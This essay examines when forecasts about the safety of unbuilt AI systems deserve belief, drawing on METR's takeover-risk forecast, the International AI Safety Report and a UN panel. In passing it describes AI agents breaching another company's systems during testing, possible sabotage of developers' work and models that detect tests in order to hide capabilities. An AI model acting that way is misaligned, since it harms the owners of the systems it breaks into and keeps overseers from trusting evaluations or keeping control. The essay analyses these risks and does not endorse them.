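# The authority of safety forecasts about technologies not yet built

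## What a safety forecast claims, and what would give it authority

A safety forecast is a claim that a future system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Engineers and scientists made such claims about nuclear reactors, spacecraft and particle colliders before anyone had switched them on, and governments acted on those claims. Official sources, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, now make statements about the safety of future general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. These future systems do not exist yet, so any reason to believe the statements has to come from something other than testing the systems. This is partly an old philosophical problem about when one person's word gives another person good reason to believe something.

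### Four kinds of claim

A short document from November 2025 contains every kind of claim that matters here. In it, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR calls this task length the model's "50% time horizon". The estimate is an *assessment*, a claim about an existing system that people can examine now.

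METR then extended the growth rate of OpenAI's earlier models and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, provided that no algorithmic breakthrough or exceptional increase in computing power broke the trend. This is a *conditional projection*, which states what follows if named conditions hold, not whether they will. METR based a *safety forecast* on this projection, concluding that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend agents that OpenAI developed in the next six months was "very low". The same document also contains a *risk forecast*, a claim that a future system could or will cause a given harm. METR warned that AI systems may be able to sabotage work at the companies that develop them, and that undetected sabotage could make takeover harder to prevent later.

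Readers easily overlook the "if" in a conditional projection. Climate scientists guard against this by distinguishing projections from predictions. Under the UN climate panel's definition, which the EU's Joint Research Centre reproduces in *Climate projection*, a projection depends on assumptions, about future emissions for example, "that may or may not be realized". The words "on-trend" make METR's safety forecast conditional too. If OpenAI had made a breakthrough in January 2026 and used it to build a dangerous agent, METR's forecast would still have been true, but a minister who had read it as "OpenAI's next agents are safe" would have been wrong. Turning the projection into that unconditional forecast requires a claim about how probable the conditions are. METR did not supply one, and wrote that it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend.

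### Why "could fail" and "will not fail" need different evidence

A safety forecast ("this will not fail") needs different evidence from a risk forecast ("this could fail") about the same system. One plausible route to the harm is enough to support the risk forecast, but an analyst making the safety forecast must cover every route, including routes that nobody has thought of.

Suppose, as an invented example of this asymmetry, that there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Someone who wants to show that the total risk is at least 1% only has to establish one route, while someone who wants to show that it is below 1% must bring all ten down to about 0.1% each and then argue that no sizeable eleventh route exists. That last step is the hard one, because a list of known routes is no evidence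 that it is complete.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the alignment of advanced AI an "evidence-of-absence problem" for this reason. While ordinary AI research demonstrates that a system can do something, safety research has to demonstrate that a system will not do something, even when users provoke it or circumstances change. A capable general-purpose system has a practically unlimited range of inputs and outputs, so nobody can count the situations that a failure rate would have to cover, and no finite set of tests is enough. Navaie mentions the aircraft design target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

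The heavier burden can also fall on the pessimist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, if people build it with current techniques, will kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the argument into four claims that must all hold: current techniques can reach superintelligence; the resulting system will not have goals compatible with human survival; it will overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure will be final. A reader who gave each claim a 90% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion a chance of about 66%. That is more than enough to say that superintelligence could kill everyone, but well short of what is needed to say that it will. Claims about what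 will or will not happen therefore need more support than claims about what could happen, whichever side makes them. Nearly every machine could cause harm, so without some idea of the probability, saying so gives a decision maker little beyond a reason to look harder.

### Two things people mean by authority

The members of a panel that issues a safety forecast may have a mandate from governments, and the document may carry an official seal. These give the panel institutional authority, meaning that it is the body entitled to report on the matter. This differs from epistemic authority, which a source has when the fact that it says something is itself a good reason to believe it.

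Philosophers draw a related distinction between practical and theoretical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a practical authority's directives are reasons to act, while a theoretical authority's judgements, such as a doctor's diagnosis, are reasons to believe. A regulator that refuses a reactor licence gives the operator a reason not to start the reactor, even if the regulator is wrong about the physics.

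The power to command and epistemic authority often go together. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) describes a fire chief who holds the power to command because of her superior knowledge of fires. When an appointment process selects for knowledge, the appointment is evidence of knowledge, but that evidence is only as good as the process. Jäger also distinguishes being taken for an authority from being in a much better position to know, and either can occur without the other. The advantage has to be substantial (someone who is right 80% of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time), and it holds only within a field and for a time. A panel of excellent machine-learning researchers therefore has epistemic authority about the models they have studied. The dispute is over whether that authority extends to models that nobody has studied, and no mandate can settle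 it.

### How a layperson can judge experts

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, who cannot judge the subject matter, could still have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts present, agreement from further experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He had in mind disputes in courtrooms and sciences where the object of study exists and can be examined. When the technology has not been built, some of these sources are weakened more than others.

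A novice can seldom check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman points out that a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent leaves some unanswered, that is some sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. When a system hasn't been built, the experts can't check some of the premises either, so the gap between expert and novice narrows because the experts know less.

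Agreement among experts is weaker evidence for a forecast than it looks. Suppose a listener gives a forecast a 50% chance of being true, and expert X is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. If expert Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if Y would have followed X just as readily had the forecast been false, Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither does the agreement of a hundred more experts like Y. Y's agreement matters only if Y was in a position to catch X's mistake. Goldman describes two ways Y could be: by making separate observations or experiments, or by working through X's reasons critically and trying to defeat them. Nobody can observe an unbuilt system. Experts can run separate experiments on its predecessors,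 but they can check the step from the predecessors to the new system only by criticizing the reasoning, so a consensus carries weight to the extent that its members have tried to refute one another.

Credentials certify that someone has mastered a field's existing methods and facts. Barrett and colleagues note that people normally justify deference by demonstrated competence in the domain, and that this justification is therefore weaker for superintelligence, where nobody has had the chance to become competent.

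Readers can see an expert's interests and biases just as easily when the technology doesn't exist yet, because these are facts about the expert. They can matter a good deal. Goldman cites research on published reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Readers can check METR's forecast for such influences too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and several premises about how OpenAI trained the model rest on assurances that METR did not independently verify. METR disclosed all of this, which counts in its favour, but readers still have to decide how far to trust the unverified assurances.

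Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that date anybody in the street there will know. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must have special knowledge, and a novice can conclude this without learning any astronomy. The first landing of a spacecraft on the Moon was persuasive for a similar reason, because people do not find a working sequence of steps among indefinitely many by luck. A forecast about an unbuilt technology also becomes checkable one day, but only after the decision to build, and for some harms too late to help anyone. Until then, a novice has only the forecaster's earlier forecasts to go on, and that record may be short. METR, for example, had by its own account been publishing forward projections for about eight months.

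### Scoring a track record

One measure for comparing forecasters' records is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about three in ten of those days. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way for the US Weather Bureau. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but it rained only about half the time when that probability was 80% or more.

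The score that bears Brier's name sums up a record in one number. In the modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 20% and 60% to two that do not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average about 0.14. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten real forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated but would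 have scored 0.42. Those forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, so calibration alone does not show skill.

Safety forecasts usually concern small probabilities, which are hard to score against outcomes. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, each year without the disaster adds only 0.0001 to the first forecaster's squared error. A single 60% forecast of something else that then fails to happen adds 0.36. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calculates how many forecasts it would take to distinguish two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never states a figure below 1%. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, it would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score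 and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. Underestimates are easier to penalize, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gave zero probability to an event that happens, but the penalty applies only after the event. A good record on elections and rainfall is therefore very weak support for the claim that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million.

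### The sceptical argument

All this suggests a simple argument against the whole enterprise.

1. A forecast has epistemic authority only if the forecaster has a record of success with such forecasts, or reached the forecast by a method that others can check.
2. A technology that nobody has built offers neither a record nor a checkable method.
3. So no forecast about the safety of an unbuilt technology has epistemic authority.

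Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower version of this case about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. "Probabilities carry no authority by themselves", they write. A forecaster can justify one by induction from a reference class (a set of similar past cases) or by deduction from a theory, and they find neither adequate for extinction from AI. That leaves personal judgement, with no way to measure whose judgement is good. They are mainly worried about alarming numbers, but if an estimate of 10% is unsupported for these reasons, so is a reassuring estimate of one in a million.

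Others who are less hostile to forecasting describe the evidence similarly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasts of when AI will match the full range of human abilities lack resolved predictions to calibrate them against. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI and says that experts often fall back on best guesses. He allows that those guesses may be the best evidence available, and proposes ways to express uncertainty other than a probability.

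The first premise seems roughly right. Some philosophers hold that an assertion gives the listener some reason to believe it even if the speaker has no track record. Goldman has a good reply. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic, you may well be entitled to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The sceptic will say that everyone who forecasts the safety of an unbuilt technology is in the blindfolded man's position, because nobody can observe the technology yet.

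The second premise is the weak one, because it can mean two things. It might mean that nobody has a record with this very object. That is true of anything unbuilt, but the first premise must then require such a record, which is absurd because it would rule out confidence in the next aircraft off an established production line and in the eclipse of 2130. The second premise might instead mean that nobody has a record with objects of this kind, or a method that anyone could test on them. That is false for many unbuilt technologies. Engineers can test a machine's components before they assemble it. Analysts can set aside the newest system in a series, forecast its properties from the older ones, and see how close they come. METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes has a date attached, so the method behind it can be corrected even though the systems it described did not exist when METR published it.

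Narayanan and Kapoor in effect concede, in discussing asteroids, that a probability can be grounded even if the event has never been observed. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts occur because they have observed thousands of small ones, can relate the size of an impact to its frequency, and are dealing with a purely physical system. A forecaster needs a reason to think that the relationship found in the observed cases will also hold for the unobserved one.

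The sceptic is still right that the step from predecessors to the new object is always an assumption, and that checking the method on old cases does not test it. How much this matters depends on how different the new object is.

### Four regimes of access

Barrett and colleagues examine what decision makers need to understand before they deploy advanced AI, including the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They place claims on a scale of "epistemic access", which depends on whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it.

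| Regime | What the evidence is about | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists and people can test it directly | The system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
| 2. The system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively | The system within the tested range, plus similar systems and past operation | The answer, in part |
| 3. Nobody has built the system, but it is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory, established practice | The argument, against precedent and theory |
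| 4. The system is unprecedented in kind | Analogies, base rates of comparable transitions, structural and theoretical argument | Only the quality of the reasoning and of the process that produced agreement |

The third row contains the answer to the sceptic. Licensing authorities, including nuclear regulators, routinely make high-stakes decisions about designs that nobody has built, using predecessors, component evidence and mature theory. The sceptical argument is strongest in the fourth row. Barrett and colleagues think there is still evidence there, but it takes more steps to get from the evidence to a conclusion, and experts contest the simplifying assumptions those steps rely on. They also think a developer can move a question from the third or fourth regime into the second by deploying a system gradually and learning from each stage.

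People disagree about which regime future AI belongs in. METR treated OpenAI's next six months of agents as incremental improvements on models it had already measured, in effect placing them in the third regime, and warned that a break in the trend would invalidate the forecast. Barrett and colleagues put the superintelligence of Yudkowsky and Soares in the fourth. Most of what governments want to know about falls between these two cases, and there is no agreed way to tell when AI has passed from one regime to the other. Barrett and colleagues judge it broadly true that capability has grown with computing power and data so far, but leave open whether this will continue all the way to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds defensible positions on both sides of the dispute over how far existing approaches can go.

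The answer probably also varies with the harm, even for the same machine. For example, the predecessors of a coding agent due next year have made plenty of mistakes in ordinary software, so a forecast of how often it will do the same can draw on their record. No predecessor has ever overpowered the people overseeing it, but that record provides much less support for a forecast that this agent won't either.

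## What official AI reports say about future systems

Two official bodies now write scientific reports on general-purpose AI for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. It published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and, in September, a brief on losing control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.

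Neither body's summary contains a safety forecast about future systems, although these two bodies would be the obvious candidates for epistemic authority on the safety of future AI, if anyone has it. The summaries mix test results, extrapolated trends, claims about what might happen and claims about what nobody can rule out. Each kind of claim needs different support, so a reader has to judge the reports sentence by sentence.

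### Who wrote the reports

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March, and over the next three months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In the UN transcript of the launch briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, says the writing took "about a month and a half".

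The Safety Report took longer, with planning beginning a year before publication. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and leads more than 30 writers, who drew on evidence that appeared before December 2025. Outside specialists read early drafts. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on a full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report covers. The writers decide which comments to accept.

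Contributing to either text does not commit an expert to any particular claim in it. The UN panel describes its text as "a broad consensus among its members" and expects no member to endorse every point. Over 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of anyone in the writing and advisory groups.

Ressa told the United Nations briefing that the panel's text was "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That can't be quite right if members may reject individual points. She also said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". That works well for describing existing systems but poorly for conveying the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose that 36 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and four put it at 30%. The average is 3.9%, and about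 three-quarters of it comes from those four members. A text based on what most members accept would leave readers with an estimate close to 1%.

The UN panel and the Safety Report are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims. When the two agree, the second adds some support to the first, but much less than a separate investigation would.

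UN officials have made larger claims for the *Preliminary Report* than the report itself does. In the launch release, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Nobody can yet verify a statement about 2030 the way outsiders can verify a test score. The phrase is generous even for present systems, because the panel complains that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

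### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies start from what they call the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more stress on the risk that the evidence will come too late to use.

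Bengio used employment as his example at the launch. Studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose a study takes 18 months and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, a rate within the range the UN panel reports. When the study comes out, the newest systems can handle tasks eight times as long as the systems in the study could. The study is still a sound assessment of the old systems, but anyone who applies it to the new ones is making a forecast.

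The dilemma explains why the evidence is thin. It is not a reason to think that AI is dangerous, since it would apply equally to a harmless technology that changed quickly. Someone who cites it in favour of early regulation must also assume that acting wrongly now would do less harm than acting too late. Bengio and colleagues don't claim this. They warn governments against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to technical advances that never become useful in practice.

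The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists harder tests, monitoring after release and incident reporting as responses. All of these produce evidence about existing systems sooner, which reduces but never eliminates the gap between the systems people have studied and the ones they have to decide about.

### Five kinds of sentence

The two reports contain at least five kinds of claim that bear on future systems.

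| Kind | Example | What it needs as support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Top scores on a hard exam for AI rose "from 8% to 45% in 16 months" (UN panel) | A record that others can check |
| Generalisation | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" (Bengio and colleagues, on loss of control) | A fair sample of systems, and tests that would have revealed the capability |
| Conditional projection | "If this rate of improvement continues", agents will soon do tasks that take programmers days or weeks (UN panel) | A well-measured trend, and a separate argument that it will continue |
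| Possibility claim | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" (UN panel) | One credible route to the outcome |
| Statement that no guarantee exists | "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" (UN panel) | A search for methods that would give a guarantee, which finds none |

The observations in these reports are their best-supported claims, but a rising test score shows only that models are doing better on the test. AI companies sometimes accidentally train models on the test answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that good results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

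The generalisation in the table is the closest the Safety Report's summary comes to reassurance. It covers every current system, including any that a company has kept private, and it depends on tests being able to detect dangerous capabilities. In the same paragraph, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If they are right, the generalisation is less reassuring.

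The Safety Report handles conditional projections carefully. It says that if the trend continues, AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. It adds that these figures assume an 80% success rate, which is probably too low for much professional work, and that the test tasks are tidier than real ones.

The UN panel is less careful in its section on AI's future path. Under the heading of *possible* trajectories, it lists "self-organizing and self-improving agents" for the long term. In the takeaway at the top of the same section, the panel drops the word "possible" and describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". It gives no dates, odds or conditions. For the medium term it lists "mature interpretability tools", which are methods for finding out what goes on inside a model, and "established governance frameworks".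 Elsewhere, the panel treats reliable control of advanced agents as an unsolved problem. A minister who read the list as a prediction would conclude that good safeguards are coming, but nothing in the section supports that.

When the panel says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, it means that nobody has a method for putting an upper limit on how often they will disobey. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they can put an upper limit on how often bridges of a given design fall down. The panel's statement is therefore more specific than a disclaimer that applies to everything. It is also not a prediction that AI will disobey, though the panel adds that agents already violate instructions in some cases.

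The two bodies have the best claim to be believed when they say that no reliable method exists today. That is a claim about the present state of their field, and experts are well placed to know what their own field cannot do. Anyone who thinks they are wrong can refute them by producing such a method.

### What counts as an "emerging risk"

Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities in one section and capabilities by 2030 in another, which helps readers keep assessments and forecasts apart. Their chapters on risk separate the two less clearly, because they focus on "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This definition covers both present harms and possible future ones. It includes scams that use AI-generated content, which criminals already commit, and loss of control, which the authors think current systems cannot cause.

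Official AI reports acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. They find robust empirical evidence for AI-generated media and weaknesses in software security, but the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. When reports put both kinds of risk under one name, strong evidence about fraud can make the whole category look well established.

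### Four paths to 2030

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI up to 2030, which they developed with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. If progress stalls, AI will quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI will be a useful assistant that can run errands online but struggles to learn new skills. If progress continues at a rapid pace, AI will do many professional tasks that might take a person a month, under high-level direction. If progress accelerates, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise its own strategic goals as circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and do not say which is most likely.

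Each scenario comes with a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. The computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved even faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. These examples show that technologies have followed all four courses, but one example of each can't show how often. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to list technologies that were improving quickly at some date, without looking at what happened next, and then count the outcomes.

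Because the scenarios come without odds, readers who accept all of them and agree on how dangerous each would be can still reach different safety forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some disaster by 2030 is 0.1% if progress stalls, 1% if it slows, 5% if it continues and 20% if it accelerates. A reader who gives these scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, respectively, gets an overall risk of about 1%. A reader who gives them 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% gets about 8%.

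At the UN launch, Bengio said governments should look for decisions that are robust whichever scenario comes about. This is a sensible way to use scenarios, and governments can start without estimating probabilities. But a government that prepares fully for acceleration will have wasted much of its effort if progress stalls, and how much waste it should accept depends on how likely each scenario is.

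### No scale for likelihood or confidence

The UN's climate panel defines words such as "likely" as ranges of probability, and it rates confidence in the evidence separately. The UN's AI panel defines no such scale in its *Preliminary Report*, and Bengio and colleagues define none in their summary, introduction or discussion of capabilities by 2030. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" without specifying whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

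The probabilities in the discussion of 2030 come from outside forecasters. In one pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report both figures without choosing between them.

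The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is also vague, since it is true whether the probability is 0.01% or 40%. For a loss of a trillion dollars, the expected cost is $100 million at 0.01% and $400 billion at 40%.

A report can reasonably leave out probabilities, because an invented one would look more solid than it is. The UN panel takes roughly this position in its September brief, where it states that no reliable estimate exists for outcomes such as human extinction. But a panel that can't say how probable an outcome is can still give a confidence rating, which only requires it to say how good its evidence is and how far its members agree.

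Without such ratings, readers can't tell why the panel leaves something out. The panel lists example areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list. The panel could be more confident about loss of control than about jobs, which would be surprising, or it could have picked other examples.

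Remarks at the launch had the same ambiguity. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." Asked later in the briefing about the economic effects, Bengio said that these depend on what AI will be capable of in five years, two years or even six months, and that "nobody knows". The two statements are compatible if Guterres was referring to the present and not the future.

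### The September brief

The UN panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had breached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

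Refusing both conclusions is the right response to weak evidence, though it may look evasive. Not knowing that something will fail is no reason to believe that it won't. The panel also isn't reassured that people stopped the agents, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that people can reliably control agents of this kind. Suppose also that people would stop such an incident 99% of the time if control is reliable, and would still stop an early one 80% of the time if it isn't. Learning that they stopped it raises the estimate only to about 55%. But the fact that the incident happened is also evidence. If the chance of an incident was 5% under reliable control and 30% otherwise, the two facts together lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but a stopped incident is reassuring overall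 only if incidents are about as likely when control is reliable as when it isn't. This evidence also concerns the agents of 2026, while a safety forecast concerns more capable ones.

The press release goes further in places, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a generalisation about safeguards everywhere. The incident is a single case from a setting where, by the panel's own account, people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel also draws on wider research about agents that pursue unintended goals. But to show that a whole model of safeguarding is failing, it would need to know how often well-designed safeguards hold.

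### Objections to the panel's framing

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) questions why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the incident as a problem of agentic AI. In their view, the agents did what the company had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules, so they took harmful shortcuts. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson see this as a failure of secure design and oversight, and their remedy is to hold the company liable.

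The two accounts of the incident have different implications for future systems. If careless engineering caused it, better-run companies should be able to avoid a repeat, and the law can push the others to improve. If current training methods give agents goals that nobody intended, careful engineering may contain the problem for a while without removing the cause. The UN panel partly accepts both accounts. It calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" but describes the training problem as the graver concern. One incident isn't enough to establish which account is right, since it would be expected under either. Similar behaviour at companies with good security, or by agents that had a legitimate way to succeed, would be evidence for the training explanation.

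Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's use of human terms for AI agents. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. The critics reply that the agents' messages only reflect what text is plausible given their training data and context.

For most purposes the shorthand is harmless, because an agent that keeps breaking into other systems is a problem whether or not it wants anything. But claims about motive imply predictions. An agent that really gives up its own reward for other agents should do so in new situations too, while an agent that produced a plausible sentence about sacrifice might not. The panel would need experiments in varied settings to tell the two apart.

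The critics' case for liability is strong for ordinary harms. A company that breaks into someone's computers should pay for the damage, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of misalignment. The case is weaker for the severe outcomes that the brief also covers. The panel points out that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. A company that expects to go bankrupt either way has little reason to care whether it causes ten billion dollars of damage or a trillion.

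Tucker and colleagues also accuse the UN panel of "structural opacity". The panel has published its members' names, its donors, its rules of conduct and an outline of how it worked. But the *Preliminary Report* contains no record of which findings members disputed or how many members disputed them. This is a serious omission for forecasts, because the spread of opinion is often the most useful thing a panel can offer.

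Some members have worried about exaggeration in the other direction. On the day the brief came out, AFP asked panel members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. In AFP's report, published by New Vision as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joelle Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people describe AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Barral also advised separating what scientists know from what they don't, which is sound advice even though, as a Google DeepMind executive, she has an interest in how the public sees AI.

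Bengio made nearly the same distinction, between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. None of the three offered evidence that the former employee was wrong. They objected to a way of talking, so it would be a mistake to read their remarks as a safety forecast.

### Older statements that time has tested

Some official statements about future AI are now old enough to check. AI100, a Stanford University project meant to run for a century, convenes a panel of experts every few years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Stone, Brooks and colleagues found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their reason was that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future.

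Humankind is still here ten years later, so the finding has held up if "imminent" meant a decade or less. But the panel gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the finding's accuracy. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that the panel judged the risk well, because small probabilities are hard to check against outcomes.

The next AI100 panel changed the emphasis. In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues wrote that it had become urgent to think about the downsides of AI's wide use. They discussed disinformation, discrimination and excessive faith in technical solutions, which were mostly harms that people could already observe. The panel did not refute the 2016 finding that AI posed no imminent threat to humankind, but its report shows how little that finding covered, since a technology can do a good deal of damage without posing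 such a threat.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, became outdated faster. In the UK government press release, Bengio presented it as a common basis for policymakers around the world. But its summary of expert opinion on AI capabilities needed correcting within about two months of 5 December 2024, when work on the text ended. Bengio had to add a note because, before publication, OpenAI announced early results from a new model, o3, which had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

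In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues checked the first edition against later events, which they found largely consistent with the rapid progress it had outlined. This is a weak test, because the first edition had said that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and almost any outcome would have fit one of the three.

Official accounts of expert opinion on loss of control have been more stable. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, said that some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some considered it a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The UN panel's brief, which came 20 months later and after one serious incident, describes similar disagreement over human marginalisation and extinction. These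 descriptions of expert opinion may be accurate, but they give no reason to prefer one group of experts to another.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the UN panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different sets of problems, and one early result cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. But a safety forecast that assumed AI would lack this ability until 2030 would have been wrong on that point by about four years.

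The February claim that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control is harder to assess, because the definition has changed. Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The summer's incident doesn't contradict their claim under that definition, since people stopped the agents. In September, the UN panel defined it as a situation in which humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is much easier to meet, and the panel declined to say that today's agents fall short of it.

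## Arguments from established theory

Nobody has to build a perpetual-motion machine to know that it won't work, because energy conservation has held in every test and also applies to machines that don't exist yet. A theory this well established can rule out a whole class of routes to a disaster, including ones nobody has thought of, which a list of known dangers can't do. A safety forecast based on theory can still be wrong if the theory doesn't fit the case or the people applying it make a mistake.

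### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this possibility in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. The report came a year after the first bomb test, but physicists had worked on the problem before the test.

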